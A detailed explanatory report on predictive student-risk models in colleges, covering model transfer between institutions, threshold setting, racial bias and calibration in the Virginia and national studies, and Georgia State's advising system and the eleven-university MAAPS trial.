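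Models borrowed from the most similar source still performed worse overall than local models. The researchers compared sets of results using the Wasserstein distance. With 23 colleges in each set, this means sorting both sets of AUCs from lowest to highest, pairing them off and averaging the differences. They called a difference notable if it exceeded 5% of the range of the data, and the difference between local models and the most similar borrowed ones did. This cut-off is their own convention and doesn't measure statistical significance.

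Choosing a model from a similar institution did not significantly improve fairness, which is consistent with the finding that the AUC gap could be predicted only weakly. At 11 of the 23 colleges, the model from the most similar institution had an AUC gap above 0.10.

### Training on a second, different college

Training on a more varied set of students might make a model fairer, but privacy rules made it hard to pool records. Yao, Cortez and Yu therefore trained a model at one institution, sent its weights to a second and continued the training there. The first institution was the most similar to the target. The second had the most different demographics among institutions with an overall similarity above 0.6, a limit meant to protect accuracy. If the lower cluster does consist of the universities, this limit excluded all of them.

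A neural network that continues training on new students tends to lose what it learned from the old ones. To limit this, the researchers used elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most at the first institution. At the second institution, the training minimises

error on the second institution's students + (λ / 2) × Σ *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight *i* after the first round and θᵢ its new value. *F*ᵢ measures how strongly the first institution's predictions depend on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Weights that made little difference at the first institution can change freely.

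Across all the target colleges, AUC stayed about the same in the second round, but the AUC gaps changed notably. The gap shrank at 8 of the 11 colleges where the first model's gap had been above 0.10, though AUC also fell at some of them.

This is weak evidence that the second round helped. If that round had only moved the gaps up or down at random, 8 or more of the 11 would have shrunk about 11% of the time. A decrease was even more likely because the researchers included only colleges whose gaps met a minimum size. AUC gaps are noisy measurements, so a college with an unusually large gap under one model will tend to have a smaller one under any other. This effect, regression to the mean, would also explain why sequential training seemed to help more when the researchers raised the minimum. Sequential training may well make models fairer, but showing this would require comparing it with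 a second round at a randomly chosen institution.

### Adapting a model without knowing who left

A college without records of past outcomes may still have records of its current students. Computer scientists have developed methods for adjusting a model to such unlabelled data, mostly to make image classifiers work on new kinds of pictures. These methods are called source-free domain adaptation because they don't need the original training data either. That is an advantage over Luzan and Brooks's reweighting method, which needs data from both institutions.

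Yao, Cortez and Yu tested three of these methods on the models trained elsewhere. Pseudo-labelling retrains the model on the students whose outcomes it predicts most confidently, treating those predictions as true. TENT adjusts a few of the network's internal settings to make its predictions more confident. SHOT keeps the model's final step fixed and adjusts how the earlier steps process a student's record, using pseudo-labels and, like TENT, favouring more confident predictions.

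The researchers were surprised to find that none of the three worked as well as it had with images, and that in many cases the adapted model did worse than the unmodified borrowed model.

A likely explanation is that all three methods reward certainty. TENT, for example, minimises the entropy of each prediction, which for a student with probability *p* of leaving is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

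This is 0.97 when *p* is 40% and 0.47 when *p* is 10%, so the method favours moving the student from 40% to 10%. That makes sense for photographs, because a picture of a cat definitely shows a cat, and a model that is uncertain has usually missed something. But a first-year student with two jobs and a C average may really have a 40% chance of leaving, and no adjustment to the model will make that student's future more certain. Pseudo-labelling can also reinforce errors. If a university's model wrongly treats part-time students as likely leavers, it will label the college's part-time students that way and then be trained on those wrong labels.

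### Moving the threshold

The simplest remedy, which keeps the model and changes only the score at which the college flags a student, worked better. Yao, Cortez and Yu compared the default threshold with two alternatives based on the target college's past outcomes: a single threshold for all students and a separate threshold for each demographic group.

Both alternatives identified notably more of the students who left. The researchers also calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the flags match the outcomes:

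MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √( (*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*) )

*TP* is the number of leavers the model flags, and *FN* is the number it misses. *FP* is the number of stayers it flags, and *TN* is the number it does not flag. An MCC of 1 means the model flags every leaver and no stayers, and 0 means its flags are unrelated to who leaves. Changing the threshold did not notably change the MCC.

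If a college catches more leavers while the MCC stays the same, it must also be flagging more students who would have stayed. An invented college where 400 of 1,000 students leave shows how large this effect can be:

| Per 1,000 students | Default threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers flagged | 160 | 260 |
| Stayers wrongly flagged | 60 | 180 |
| All students flagged | 220 | 440 |
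| Share of flags that are correct | 73% | 59% |
| MCC | 0.35 | 0.35 |

With the new threshold, the college identifies 100 more of the students who will leave, but its advisers have twice as many students to contact. That is worthwhile if contact means a text message. If it means an hour's appointment and the advisers can see only 220 students, the new threshold doesn't help, because the model still ranks the students in the same order.

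Using a separate threshold for each group also made error rates more similar, both between men and women and between minority and other students. A single local threshold made no notable difference. The researchers measured the disparity with equalized odds, which averages the difference between groups in the share of leavers the model flags and the difference in the share of stayers it correctly does not flag. For example, if a single threshold flags 70% of the men who leave and 50% of the women who leave, and wrongly flags 30% of the men who stay and 16% of the women who stay, the score is (20 + 14) / 2 = 17 points. The ideal score is 0. Lowering the threshold for women and raising it slightly for men could bring both pairs of figures close together.

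Changing the threshold can't fix a model that ranks one group badly. If a model's AUC is 0.80 for men and 0.58 for women, a lower threshold for women will find more of those who leave, but mostly because it flags more women overall, whether or not they leave. Because the AUC gap stays the same, the fairness gains from thresholds and from sequential training are on different measures, and we can't tell from the study which remedy is fairer. Yao, Cortez and Yu also assessed thresholds for sex and minority status only one at a time.

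To set a local threshold, a college needs to know what share of its past students left, which most colleges can work out from their overall retention rate. If 40% usually leave, for example, the college could flag the 40% of students with the highest predicted risk. Setting a separate threshold for each group requires each group's departure rate, and at a small college these rates will be unreliable. For a group of 40 past students with a departure rate of 40%, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. The college would also have to check whether it may lawfully apply different thresholds by race or sex.

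### The same remedy in three German courses

Thresholds were also decisive in *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces*, the April 2026 study of three computer science courses at two German universities. It used students' weekly activity in online exercises and other course materials to predict who would fail the final exam or barely pass. By that definition, 62% and 56% of students were at risk in the two courses at the first university, compared with 14% in the course at the second.

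When the researchers applied a model from the course with 56% of students at risk at the second university and kept its original threshold, its classifications were generally close to random. Resetting the threshold to match the share of students at risk in the new course improved the classifications substantially but did not change the AUC.

The original threshold failed because the odds of being at risk were almost eight times lower in the second course than in the first. If that had been the only difference between the courses, a student with a score of 50% in the second course would have had an actual risk of about 11%.

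The researchers also tried Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts a model's scores into more accurate probabilities. They fitted the curve to data from the original course. The scaling helped when they moved the model to the other course at the same university, but at the second university the model still overestimated students' risk. A correction based on outcomes at one institution can't adjust for a different base rate at another, so a vendor's assurance that it has calibrated its model means little unless it used data from the buyer's own students.

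The threshold results are a best case, because the researchers used the actual share of at-risk students, which nobody knows until the exam is over. A college with a stable retention rate can estimate this share closely from past years, but one that has just changed its admissions or grading can't. The study is also small and predicts exam results instead of retention. Its agreement with the community college study is still encouraging, because the two used different kinds of data in different countries.

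### Why the four universities gave a more hopeful result

Gardner and colleagues, who studied four universities, and Yao, Cortez and Yu, who studied community colleges, found similar results for direct transfer, which performed inconsistently and depended on the source. Yao, Cortez and Yu found that even models from the most similar source fell short of local ones. Gardner and colleagues concluded that borrowed models could match local ones, but that conclusion concerned voting transfer, which averages several institutions' models. Yao, Cortez and Yu did not test voting transfer.

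The community college study could also detect smaller drops in performance. It had 23 target institutions instead of 4, and community colleges lose a far larger share of their students than most of the four universities did, which makes AUC estimates more precise. Some of the apparent matches in the four-university study may have been drops too small for it to detect.

The choice of model may also explain part of the difference. Simple penalised regressions transferred best in both the four-university study and the German one, whereas Yao, Cortez and Yu used a neural network throughout. A flexible model can learn quirks of the college whose data it was trained on, which would make it more accurate there but less accurate elsewhere. Some of the loss they measured might disappear with a simpler model, but they didn't report results for one.

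How well a model works at a new college probably also depends on how similar that college is to the one where the model was trained. The four universities were at least alike in that all their students were starting bachelor's degrees. A community college differs more from a research university. A model from another community college in the same state may work better than the models most colleges would buy, because colleges in one state system often share funding rules, transfer agreements and data definitions, while a vendor's source colleges could be anywhere in the country.

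Neither study included a commercial product. A vendor that trains its models on each college's own data, as EAB and Civitas say they do, avoids these losses but not the other problems with that data. Yao, Cortez and Yu did not try pooling many colleges' records, as a vendor or consortium might. Their models learned from one institution or from two in turn. A pooled model could do better because the peculiarities of any single college would matter less. A vote among models from the 22 other community colleges could also do better, and it would need only the target college's current student records in the shared format.

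## Virginia's community colleges and a national sample: how the errors fall

Researchers based mostly at the University of Virginia have built student-risk models from the records of the state's 23 community colleges. Because they had the models as well as the scores, they could change one part at a time and see which students each change affected, which a college that buys its scores can't do.

### Six methods with similar accuracy

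Kelli Bird, Benjamin Castleman, Zachary Mabel and Yifeng Song, writing in Education Next, compared six ways of predicting whether a student would earn a college credential within six years. Their data covered 331,254 degree-seeking students who entered between summer 2007 and summer 2012. About 34% earned a credential, from either a community college or a four-year college.

The simpler methods are logistic regression, ordinary least squares (which adds up weighted predictors) and a Cox model (which estimates the time until an event). A random forest, XGBoost and a recurrent neural network need more computing power. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and a recurrent neural network processes a student's terms in order.

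| Method | AUC | Correct predictions per 33,000 students |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.878 | 27,119 |
| Logistic regression | 0.882 | 123 more |
| Cox model | 0.879 | about 85 fewer |
| Random forest | 0.889 | about 85 fewer |
| XGBoost | 0.902 | 681 more |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.896 | 287 more |

Least squares, the oldest and simplest of the six methods, correctly predicted whether a student would graduate 82% of the time. Predicting that nobody would graduate would have been correct 66% of the time. XGBoost, the best method, was two percentage points more accurate than least squares.

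How the researchers prepared the data mattered much more. Their first least-squares model used each past student's full record and a few basic predictors, and had an AUC of 0.761. But a college wants scores for current students, many of whom have been enrolled for only a term or two, so the researchers cut the past records short at random to match the range of enrolment lengths among current students. This raised the AUC to 0.811. Adding more detailed predictors, such as grades in each term and enrolment at other colleges, raised it to 0.877. An analyst who knows the college's records well could get most of this benefit with ordinary software.

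Small decisions about data can matter at universities too. In *Understanding Predictive Models of Student Success with a Multiverse Analysis*, Tang, Harvey and colleagues (2025) built a first-year retention model at a public research university in 6,912 ways, one for every combination of eleven choices. The models ranked students less well when the researchers balanced the training data by discarding records of students who returned. Dropping students with missing data produced better rankings than filling in the gaps. That may overstate the models' performance in practice, because students with incomplete records were probably left out of the test as well, and a real college would still have to score them.

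### The same accuracy, different students

Bird, Castleman, Mabel and Song then compared the students each model placed in the riskiest tenth. The simple methods mostly agreed. Logistic regression's riskiest tenth included 86% of the students in least squares' riskiest tenth, but XGBoost's included only 60% of them. The random forest and the neural network agreed on just half of their riskiest tenth. Agreement was worse for students at more moderate risk. No two methods, including the simple ones, agreed on even 70% of the students in the third-riskiest tenth.

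If a college uses a least-squares model to fill 100 places in a mentoring programme, switching to XGBoost would replace about 40 of the students. The college would have no reason to notice, since the two models' AUCs differ by only 0.024.

Models can disagree this much because many students have almost the same risk. Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, built a similar model of degree completion for the same colleges. Among the 30% of students with the lowest scores, only about 4% of White students and 3% of Black students earned a credential. Two models can pick quite different students from this group and both be right about nearly all of them. The disagreement therefore wastes few places, but chance decides which of many equally needy students get one.

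A college that sees only one vendor's score can't tell which names on its list depend on the vendor's choice of method. Education Next reports that the results of complex models also changed more depending on which students, colleges and predictors were included. A student's rating could therefore change from yellow to red after a routine update, even if the student had done nothing differently. An adviser who knows that a student just above the threshold is struggling should feel free to give that student the place of one just below it, since the model offers little reason to prefer either.

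Researchers in other fields disagree about how common this problem is. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that relying on a single medical model exposes some patients to predictions that depend on a random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studied a system that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend and found that similarly accurate models agreed far more often than in the theoretical worst case. Those models may have been more alike than a regression and a neural network are, which would fit with the close agreement among Virginia's simple methods.

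The recidivism study recommends giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. For a college offering help, the equivalent would be to use the highest risk, so that a student flagged by either model gets a place. If each model flagged 100 students and 60 were on both lists, the college would need 140 places.

### Equal scores and unequal results

Bird and colleagues (2023) examined whether Black and White students with the same score were equally likely to succeed. They built two logistic regression models, neither of which included race. One predicts whether a student will finish a course with a C or better, and the other whether a student will earn a degree or certificate within six years.

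| | Course model | Degree model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4,414,694 course enrolments, 2014–2018 | 323,182 students who entered 2007–2012 |
| Test data | 754,209 course enrolments, 2019 | 62,618 students who entered 2012–2013 |
| White students who succeed | 79.8% | 39.2% |
| Black students who succeed | 69.4% | 22.4% |
| AUC, White students | 0.801 | 0.893 |
| AUC, Black students | 0.777 | 0.880 |

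Both models rank Black students slightly less accurately, but the researchers were more concerned about calibration. In the course model, Black students passed less often than White students with similar scores, at nearly every score level. If colleges offered help to the 30% of students with the lowest scores, 53.8% of the White students selected would have passed anyway, compared with 47.2% of the Black students. Because the model overestimated Black students' chances of passing, some of them would miss out on help while White students at lower risk received it.

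To measure this bias, the researchers simulated a fairer selection with the same number of places. They repeatedly replaced the White student who had only just been selected with the Black student who had come closest to being selected, until the two selected groups had the same success rate. With places for the riskiest tenth of course enrolments, the number of Black students selected rose by 23.3% and the number of White students fell by 14%. The share of all Black students who were selected rose from 14.1% to 17.3%.

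The paper doesn't give a headcount, but these percentages imply that about 32 of every 1,000 Black students would be wrongly passed over. Put another way, of every 100 places given to Black or White students, about nine would go to a different student. These figures count course enrolments, so a student taking four courses can be counted four times.

The simulation probably overstates the bias, because it compares the average results of everyone selected. Suppose every score is right, but most of the Black students selected have a 20% chance of success and most of the White students selected have a 50% chance. The averages would differ, and the procedure would start swapping students even though the model was unbiased. In the course model, the gap between students with similar scores shows that at least some of the bias is real.

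The evidence of bias in the degree model is weaker. Black and White students with similar scores had similar results in the low and middle score ranges, and Black students were overrepresented in the lowest tenth of scores. Much of the bias the simulation found may therefore come from comparing averages. Any bias also matters less here, because nearly everyone in the lowest 30% needed help, whatever their race.

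The pattern across thresholds also changed between versions of the study. In the working paper, bias in the course model was similar at every threshold, ranging from 23.3% to 25.4%. Bias in the degree model was 4.4% for the riskiest half of students and nearly four times as large for the riskiest tenth. The published version, *Are algorithms biased in education?* (Bird, Castleman and Song, 2025), reports a ratio of over five for the degree model, while in the course model it reports more bias for the riskiest half than for the riskiest tenth. In both versions, too few Black students would get help, but a college shouldn't rely on the exact figures.

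### What caused the bias and what reduced it

Bird and colleagues tested several explanations by rebuilding the models.

Adding race to the course model reduced its bias considerably and left its AUC almost unchanged. Black students' odds of passing were about three-quarters of those predicted from the other variables, so a Black student with a predicted 75% chance had a true chance of about 69%. Using separate models for Black and White students also reduced the bias. But in the degree model, race had almost no effect once the other predictors were known. Adding race made the bias slightly worse, and using separate models made it much worse at most thresholds.

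This would be hard to predict, because the same team built both models with the same colleges' data, yet the same correction helped one and harmed the other. At the large university that Yu, Lee and Kizilcec studied, including race and three other attributes made minority students look very slightly less risky, while in Virginia's course model, including race made Black students look riskier.

The bias did not seem to come from having too few Black students in the training data. When the researchers discarded other students' records until Black students made up half of the data, the bias hardly changed in the course model and got worse for the students at highest risk in the degree model. The bias also did not come from Black and White students choosing different courses or programmes, since models built for a single popular course or programme were generally no less biased.

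They also built separate models for the five largest colleges. Bias varied from college to college, but these local models were not meaningfully less biased than the one trained on the whole system. For a college choosing between a pooled model and a local one, local training may improve accuracy without making the scores any fairer.

Short student records explained more of the bias. In the course sample, Black students in the test data were 17% more likely than White students to have been enrolled for only one term, and in the degree sample they were 25% more likely. A new student has no college GPA or completed credits, so the prediction has to be based on information such as age, programme and the course's usual grades. Bias among first-term students was more than double that among returning students. Building separate models for the two groups reduced it only modestly.

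The records may also contain less of the information needed to predict outcomes for Black students. Even when the researchers fitted a degree model to Black students alone, its AUC on the training data was 0.860, compared with 0.885 for a model fitted to White students alone. They suggest adding high-school transcripts, surveys or activity in the learning management system. This could plausibly help, but they didn't have the data to test it.

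### False predictions in a national sample

In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) used the Education Longitudinal Study, a federal survey that followed a nationally representative sample of students who were in tenth grade in 2002. They kept the students who attended a four-year institution and predicted which of them would have a bachelor's degree eight years after their expected high school graduation.

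The dataset had 15,244 students and 27 predictors, including grades, family background and characteristics of the high school. The main results exclude everyone with missing data. The researchers trained the models on 80% of the students, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. They tried a single decision tree, a random forest, logistic regression and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups. All four were right about 77% of the time, compared with roughly 70% for predicting that everyone would graduate.

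No vendor sells this model. The students in the survey are now about 40, they attended four-year colleges, and the survey has no weekly record of what they did online. The study shows how errors can be distributed when a model uses ordinary predictors, but it doesn't give the error rates of Navigate or any other product.

The next table gives the random forest's errors. The last three columns combine the published error rates with each group's graduation rate.

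| Group | Graduates predicted to fail | Non-graduates predicted to succeed | False failures per 1,000 | False successes per 1,000 | All errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12% | 65% | 86 | 184 | 270 |
| Asian | 6% | 73% | 44 | 199 | 242 |
| Black | 19% | 33% | 106 | 146 | 252 |
| Hispanic | 21% | 28% | 133 | 103 | 236 |

Among students who graduated, the model was about three times as likely to have predicted failure for Black or Hispanic students as for Asian students. It also failed to identify most of the White and Asian students who didn't graduate.

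The random forest made slightly fewer errors per 1,000 Black or Hispanic students than per 1,000 White students, but more of its errors for Black and Hispanic students were false predictions of failure. In AERA's press release announcing the study, *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* (2024), Gándara says that models make more errors for Black and Hispanic students. The random forest's figures don't support that if all errors count equally.

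The model overestimated how many Black and White students would graduate. It predicted that 60% of Black students would graduate, and 56% did. For White students it predicted 84%, and 72% did. A model that gives yes-or-no answers tends to overpredict the more common outcome. If a group's graduation rate is 72%, most of its members will have a predicted chance above 50%, so the model will predict that they graduate, including many who won't.

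### Offering help and denying admission

Which of these errors does more harm depends on what the college does with the prediction.

When a college uses predictions to offer tutoring, a false prediction of success does more harm, because a student who needed help doesn't get it. By the figures above, that would happen to 65% of the White students who needed help and 33% of the Black students. Gándara and Anahideh acknowledge in their Brookings article that a biased model could overlook White and Asian students who are at greater risk.

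In admissions, a false prediction of failure is much more serious, because the college turns away someone who would have graduated. Among students who would have graduated, the college would reject 19% of Black students, 21% of Hispanic students, 12% of White students and 6% of Asian students. It would never discover these mistakes, because it can't observe how rejected applicants would have done. When the model falsely predicts success, the college admits a student who leaves without a degree, possibly in debt, but who at least had the chance to graduate.

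The national model can't be used for admissions as it stands. According to Brookings, its predictors include first-year GPA and college credits, which applicants don't have yet. Without them, the predictions would probably be worse. The data also include only students already accepted by a four-year college.

Who is harmed by poor calibration also depends on how a college uses the predictions. Virginia's models overestimated Black students' chances of success at some scores, so some of these students would miss out if the college offered help to those with the lowest scores. Bird and colleagues point out that the same error would benefit Black students if a college used the degree model to choose students for an honours programme, because the college would select some Black students who were less likely to graduate than White students it left out.

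### How both studies can be right

The two studies measured different things, so one appears to show that models are too pessimistic about Black students and the other that they are too optimistic. Gándara and colleagues grouped students by their actual outcomes and measured how often the model had been wrong, while Bird and colleagues looked at how students with a given score went on to do.

An invented college shows how a model can produce both results at once. It gives each student a 20% or a 60% risk of leaving and flags those at 60%:

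| Per 1,000 students | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Scored at 20%, not flagged | 800, of whom 120 leave (15%) | 500, of whom 125 leave (25%) |
| Scored at 60%, flagged | 200, of whom 110 leave (55%) | 500, of whom 325 leave (65%) |
| Stayers wrongly flagged | 90 of 770 (12%) | 175 of 550 (32%) |
| Leavers missed | 120 of 230 (52%) | 125 of 450 (28%) |

At each score, Black students are more likely to leave than White students, so the model underestimates their risk. Yet Black students who stay are nearly three times as likely as White students who stay to be flagged unnecessarily, because many more Black students have high scores.

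Virginia's real models show the same pattern. Bird and colleagues also counted errors the usual way, predicting success for anyone whose score was above the average success rate. Their published figures imply that the course model falsely predicted failure for about 21% of the Black students who passed and 14% of the White students who did. For the degree model, the figures are about 36% and 20%. The gaps in the national sample are in the same direction. Gándara and colleagues don't report calibration by race, so it is unknown whether their model also underestimated Black students' risk at a given score.

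No correction can remove both problems completely while the groups' base rates differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) sets out the conflict. Suppose a share *p* of a group leaves. Let *a* be the average risk score of the leavers and *b* the average score of the stayers. If the scores are calibrated, the average score for the whole group must equal the share who leave:

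*p* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Rearranging gives

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *b* / (1 − *a*)

If leavers have the same average score in both groups, and so do stayers, the right-hand side is the same for both groups, so the left-hand side, the odds of leaving, must be too. When one group leaves more often, a calibrated model must therefore give different average scores to the two groups' leavers, to their stayers, or to both. The only exception is perfect prediction, where every leaver scores 100% and every stayer 0%.

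A college with too few advisers should care more about what Bird and colleagues measured, because it can advise only a fixed number of students and wants to know whether anyone left off the list has a higher risk than someone on it. False predictions of failure are the better measure when a prediction could deny a student an opportunity, such as admission or a difficult major.

### What bias mitigation achieved

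Gándara and colleagues tested four ways of making their models fairer, two of which change the training data. Reweighting gives more influence to successful students from groups with lower graduation rates, but it made little difference to the random forest. The disparate impact remover alters the other predictors so that they reveal less about a student's race, and it reduced the disparities, most noticeably for Black students.

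The other two build fairness into the training. Exponentiated gradient reduction, which repeatedly adjusts the weight of each training record to meet a fairness target, worked best overall, though it helped Hispanic students more than Black students. The meta-fair classifier searches for the most accurate model that satisfies a chosen set of fairness measures. It narrowed the gaps in error rates but not the gap in how often the model predicted success. Its results also varied more across splits of the data.

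None of the four methods removed the disparities. Three of them lowered accuracy by at most one or two points, while the meta-fair classifier raised it by 10 to 17 points. That gain is suspicious because a fairness requirement rules out some of the available models, so it shouldn't raise accuracy this much unless the original model was poorly fitted or the comparison was uneven.

A Brookings article reports that methods of the second type cut false predictions of failure among Hispanic graduates from 21% to about 2%. That would be a large improvement in admissions. But a model can reach 2% by predicting success for nearly every Hispanic student, and the article doesn't give the rate of false predictions of success for that group. If that rate rose, a college using the model to offer help would miss more of the Hispanic students who needed it.

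All four methods also require access to the training data or the training process, which a college that buys its model rarely has. Such a college can usually adjust only the scores or flags it receives. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tests such adjustments on early-warning systems that a vendor controls. The adjustment that came closest to equal flag rates set a separate threshold for each group so that about half of every group was flagged. But at a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would then have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term and could no longer tell from the flags whom to call first.

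*Fairness Theatre* also tested a method designed to help minority groups. When the researchers specified the majority as the disadvantaged group, the method changed no predictions. A college where most students belong to the group it is concerned about, as at many historically Black universities, could install a correction like this and get the same scores as before.

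## Georgia State's advising system and the eleven-university trial

Even an accurate and fair score is useful only if it leads to help that works. People who believe that scores do lead to such help usually cite Georgia State University, a public university in Atlanta with more than 50,000 students. Ithaka S+R's *Building a Pathway to Student Success at Georgia State University* reports that its six-year graduation rate rose from 32% in 2003 to 54% in 2014. Over roughly the same period, the share of students eligible for Pell grants rose from 31% to 58%, so the university did not raise its graduation rate by enrolling richer students. Georgia State later led a randomised trial of its approach at eleven universities, and the trial found no average effect on graduation.

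### The alerts and the advisers

Tim Renick, the administrator in charge of student success, signed a contract with EAB in 2011, before the company had a prototype. According to Barshay and Aslanian, EAB searched 140,000 student records spanning ten years for early signs that a student would drop out. It found 800 such signs, when Renick had expected a few dozen.

Accounts differ on what the 800 are. Barshay and Aslanian describe them as "marker courses", early courses whose grades predict success in harder ones later. Klempin, Grant and Ramos (2018), in *Practitioner Perspectives on the Use of Predictive Analytics in Targeted Advising*, describe a wider set of risk factors, including signing up for a course the student doesn't need. Many of the alerts depend on the student's major. A B-minus in introductory English is a warning for a future nurse, because students with that grade often did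 badly in biology, chemistry and anatomy, but accounting students have graduated after a C in the same course.

The system updates students' records every night and notifies advisers of new risks, according to AGB (2019), an association of university governing boards. Renick told the student newspaper, the Georgia State Signal, that advisers had initiated more than 51,000 face-to-face meetings to discuss alerts.

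To staff those meetings, Georgia State hired 42 advisers when it launched the system. Klempin and colleagues report that this cut the number of students per adviser from over 700 to 300, but Renick told Barshay and Aslanian that it fell from 1,000 to 500. Assuming an adviser costs $70,000 a year with benefits, the 42 advisers cost about $2.9 million a year, roughly twenty times the $150,000 that Georgia State paid EAB. Renick estimates that each extra percentage point on the graduation rate brings in $3 million a year in tuition and fees. By that estimate, the software and the new advisers would pay for themselves if they raised the rate by about one point.

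### Why the graduation gains can't be credited to the model

The biggest problem is timing, because students in the 2014 figure entered in 2008 and had already spent four years at Georgia State when the alerts began in 2012. The alerts may have helped some of them finish, but they can't explain most of a rise that began in 2003. Students who entered in 2012 had the alerts throughout, and their six-year rate should appear in the figure for 2018. Tugend's *The Evolving State of Predictive Analytics* (2020) gives that figure as 55%, only one point higher than in 2014.

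Georgia State was also changing many other things. EAB's own *Georgia State Case Study* (2019) lists redesigned courses, extra instruction, learning communities for first-year students and small grants as reforms that came before the company's product. The Georgia State Signal also mentions a plan to double scholarships and a summer programme for at-risk students. The small grants pay overdue bills for students the university is about to drop for non-payment. Georgia State gave out more than 13,000 in six years, averaging $900 each and totalling nearly $12 million. Burning Glass Institute (2026) treated advising as one of four separate programmes when it studied the later careers of Georgia State's students.

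*More students graduating from Georgia public colleges, universities* reports that graduation has also improved across the state's whole public university system since 2011, when the system joined a national campaign to raise completion rates. According to EAB, state funding depended partly on those improvements, so Georgia State had a financial reason to try many measures at once.

The university's more recent figures have the same weakness. Georgia CEO's *Georgia State University Reports Record Growth in Bachelor's Degree Completion & Student Success* (2025) reports a record 5,652 bachelor's degrees in 2024–25, a third more than in 2010–11. A count of degrees can also rise because more students enrol.

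### What the trial tested

The trial, called Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), took place at the eleven large public universities that then made up the University Innovation Alliance. They included Arizona State, Ohio State, Purdue and Central Florida. Georgia State led the project with a federal grant, and the research organisation Ithaka S+R evaluated it.

Students were eligible if they were entering college for the first time in fall 2016 and either qualified for a Pell grant or were in the first generation of their family to attend college. The evaluators randomly selected 10,946 of about 20,000 eligible students and randomly assigned each to the new advising or to their university's usual advising. They later removed students who turned out to be ineligible or had opted out, leaving 10,037. According to Arnold Ventures' *Long-Term Follow-Up of a Randomized Controlled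 Trial*, 80% of those selected were Pell-eligible and 53% were first-generation.

Most of the trial's advisers started with 150 students or fewer. According to *Interim Findings Report from the MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Alamuddin, Rossman and Kurzweil, 2019), advisers were supposed to keep a spreadsheet for each of their students showing the courses needed to graduate, review it each term and discuss it with the student at least once a year. They were also supposed to watch for alerts, such as a poor grade, a dropped course or a change of major, and contact the student when one appeared. Some alerts came from predictive software and others from instructors' emails.

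The trial therefore tested a package of adviser time, planning and alerts. It can't separate the contribution of the predictive model from the rest.

### What happened to credits, grades and retention

*MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Alamuddin and colleagues, 2021) reports the results after four years, and a final report with the same title (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) gives the results after six. An asterisk marks a difference the evaluators counted as statistically significant.

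| | All 11, usual advising | All 11, trial advising | Georgia State, usual advising | Georgia State, trial advising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPA after four years | 2.87 | 2.88 | 2.94 | 3.10* |
| Credits after four years | 109.5 | 109.5 | 85.5 | 91.1* |
| Graduated or still enrolled after four years | 80% | 79% | 76% | 80% |
| Graduated within four years | 42% | 43% | 29% | 33% |
| Graduated or still enrolled after six years | 77% | 76% | 72% | 77% |
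| Graduated within six years | 70% | 70% | 61% | 68%* |

The enrolment and graduation figures come from a national database, so a student who moved to another college and graduated there counts as a success.

Across all eleven universities, the package made no detectable difference to any of these outcomes. The trial was large enough to rule out an average gain in six-year graduation of more than about two percentage points, so its null result is much more informative than those from the four-university study of borrowed models. Barshay and Aslanian mention Arizona State as another university whose graduation rate rose after it adopted predictive analytics, but in the trial the extra advising had no significant effect there.

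At Georgia State, treated students were seven points more likely to graduate within six years, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 13 points. Some of that difference could be due to chance. The final report counts a result as significant if it would arise by chance less than 10% of the time. With two outcomes at each of eleven universities, about two of the 22 results would be expected to pass that test even if the advising had no effect. Two did pass: Georgia State's graduation gain and a five-point fall in persistence (having graduated or still being enrolled) at the University of California, Riverside.

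But Georgia State designed the programme, so it was the most likely of the eleven universities to see it work. The gain in grades there is also harder to attribute to luck, since a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in a thousand at a single university. The effect is probably real, but it may well be smaller than seven points.

Nearly all of the gain went to Black students, whose graduation rate was 70% with the trial's advising and 55% without it. For other students the rates were 69% and 68%. Rossman and colleagues suggest that Black students benefited more because they had more contact with advisers, but they averaged only 23.3 logged interactions over four years, compared with 21.2. Two extra interactions seem unlikely to explain why Black students gained 15 points and other students gained one. The evaluators added this comparison partway through the study, and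 it involves only 418 Black students, so another trial would need to confirm the result. They found no evidence that advising steered students into easier majors, as critics of Navigate had feared, since Black students were as likely as others to be majoring in science, technology, engineering or maths (16%).

### Why it worked only at Georgia State

Staffing is one possible explanation. Six universities lost advisers or other project staff by the end of the second year, and caseloads there rose well above 150. But Georgia State had turnover too, with five people filling three adviser posts during the first four years. Its advisers also contacted students no more often than advisers elsewhere.

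A better explanation is that most universities never fully delivered the programme. Eight left students with their existing departmental adviser and added the trial's adviser as a second one. Students were confused about the second adviser's role, and many preferred the first. At four universities, between a third and a half of treated students had not met their trial adviser in person after two years. A few universities had no working alert system for the first half of the programme. Georgia State already had a central advising office and years of practice with alerts, so its trial adviser could be the student's only adviser.

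One other university also made the trial's adviser the student's sole adviser, but it had no significant gains. It had two advisers for most of the project instead of the planned three, and it set up its alerts late. So no other university in the trial did everything Georgia State did.

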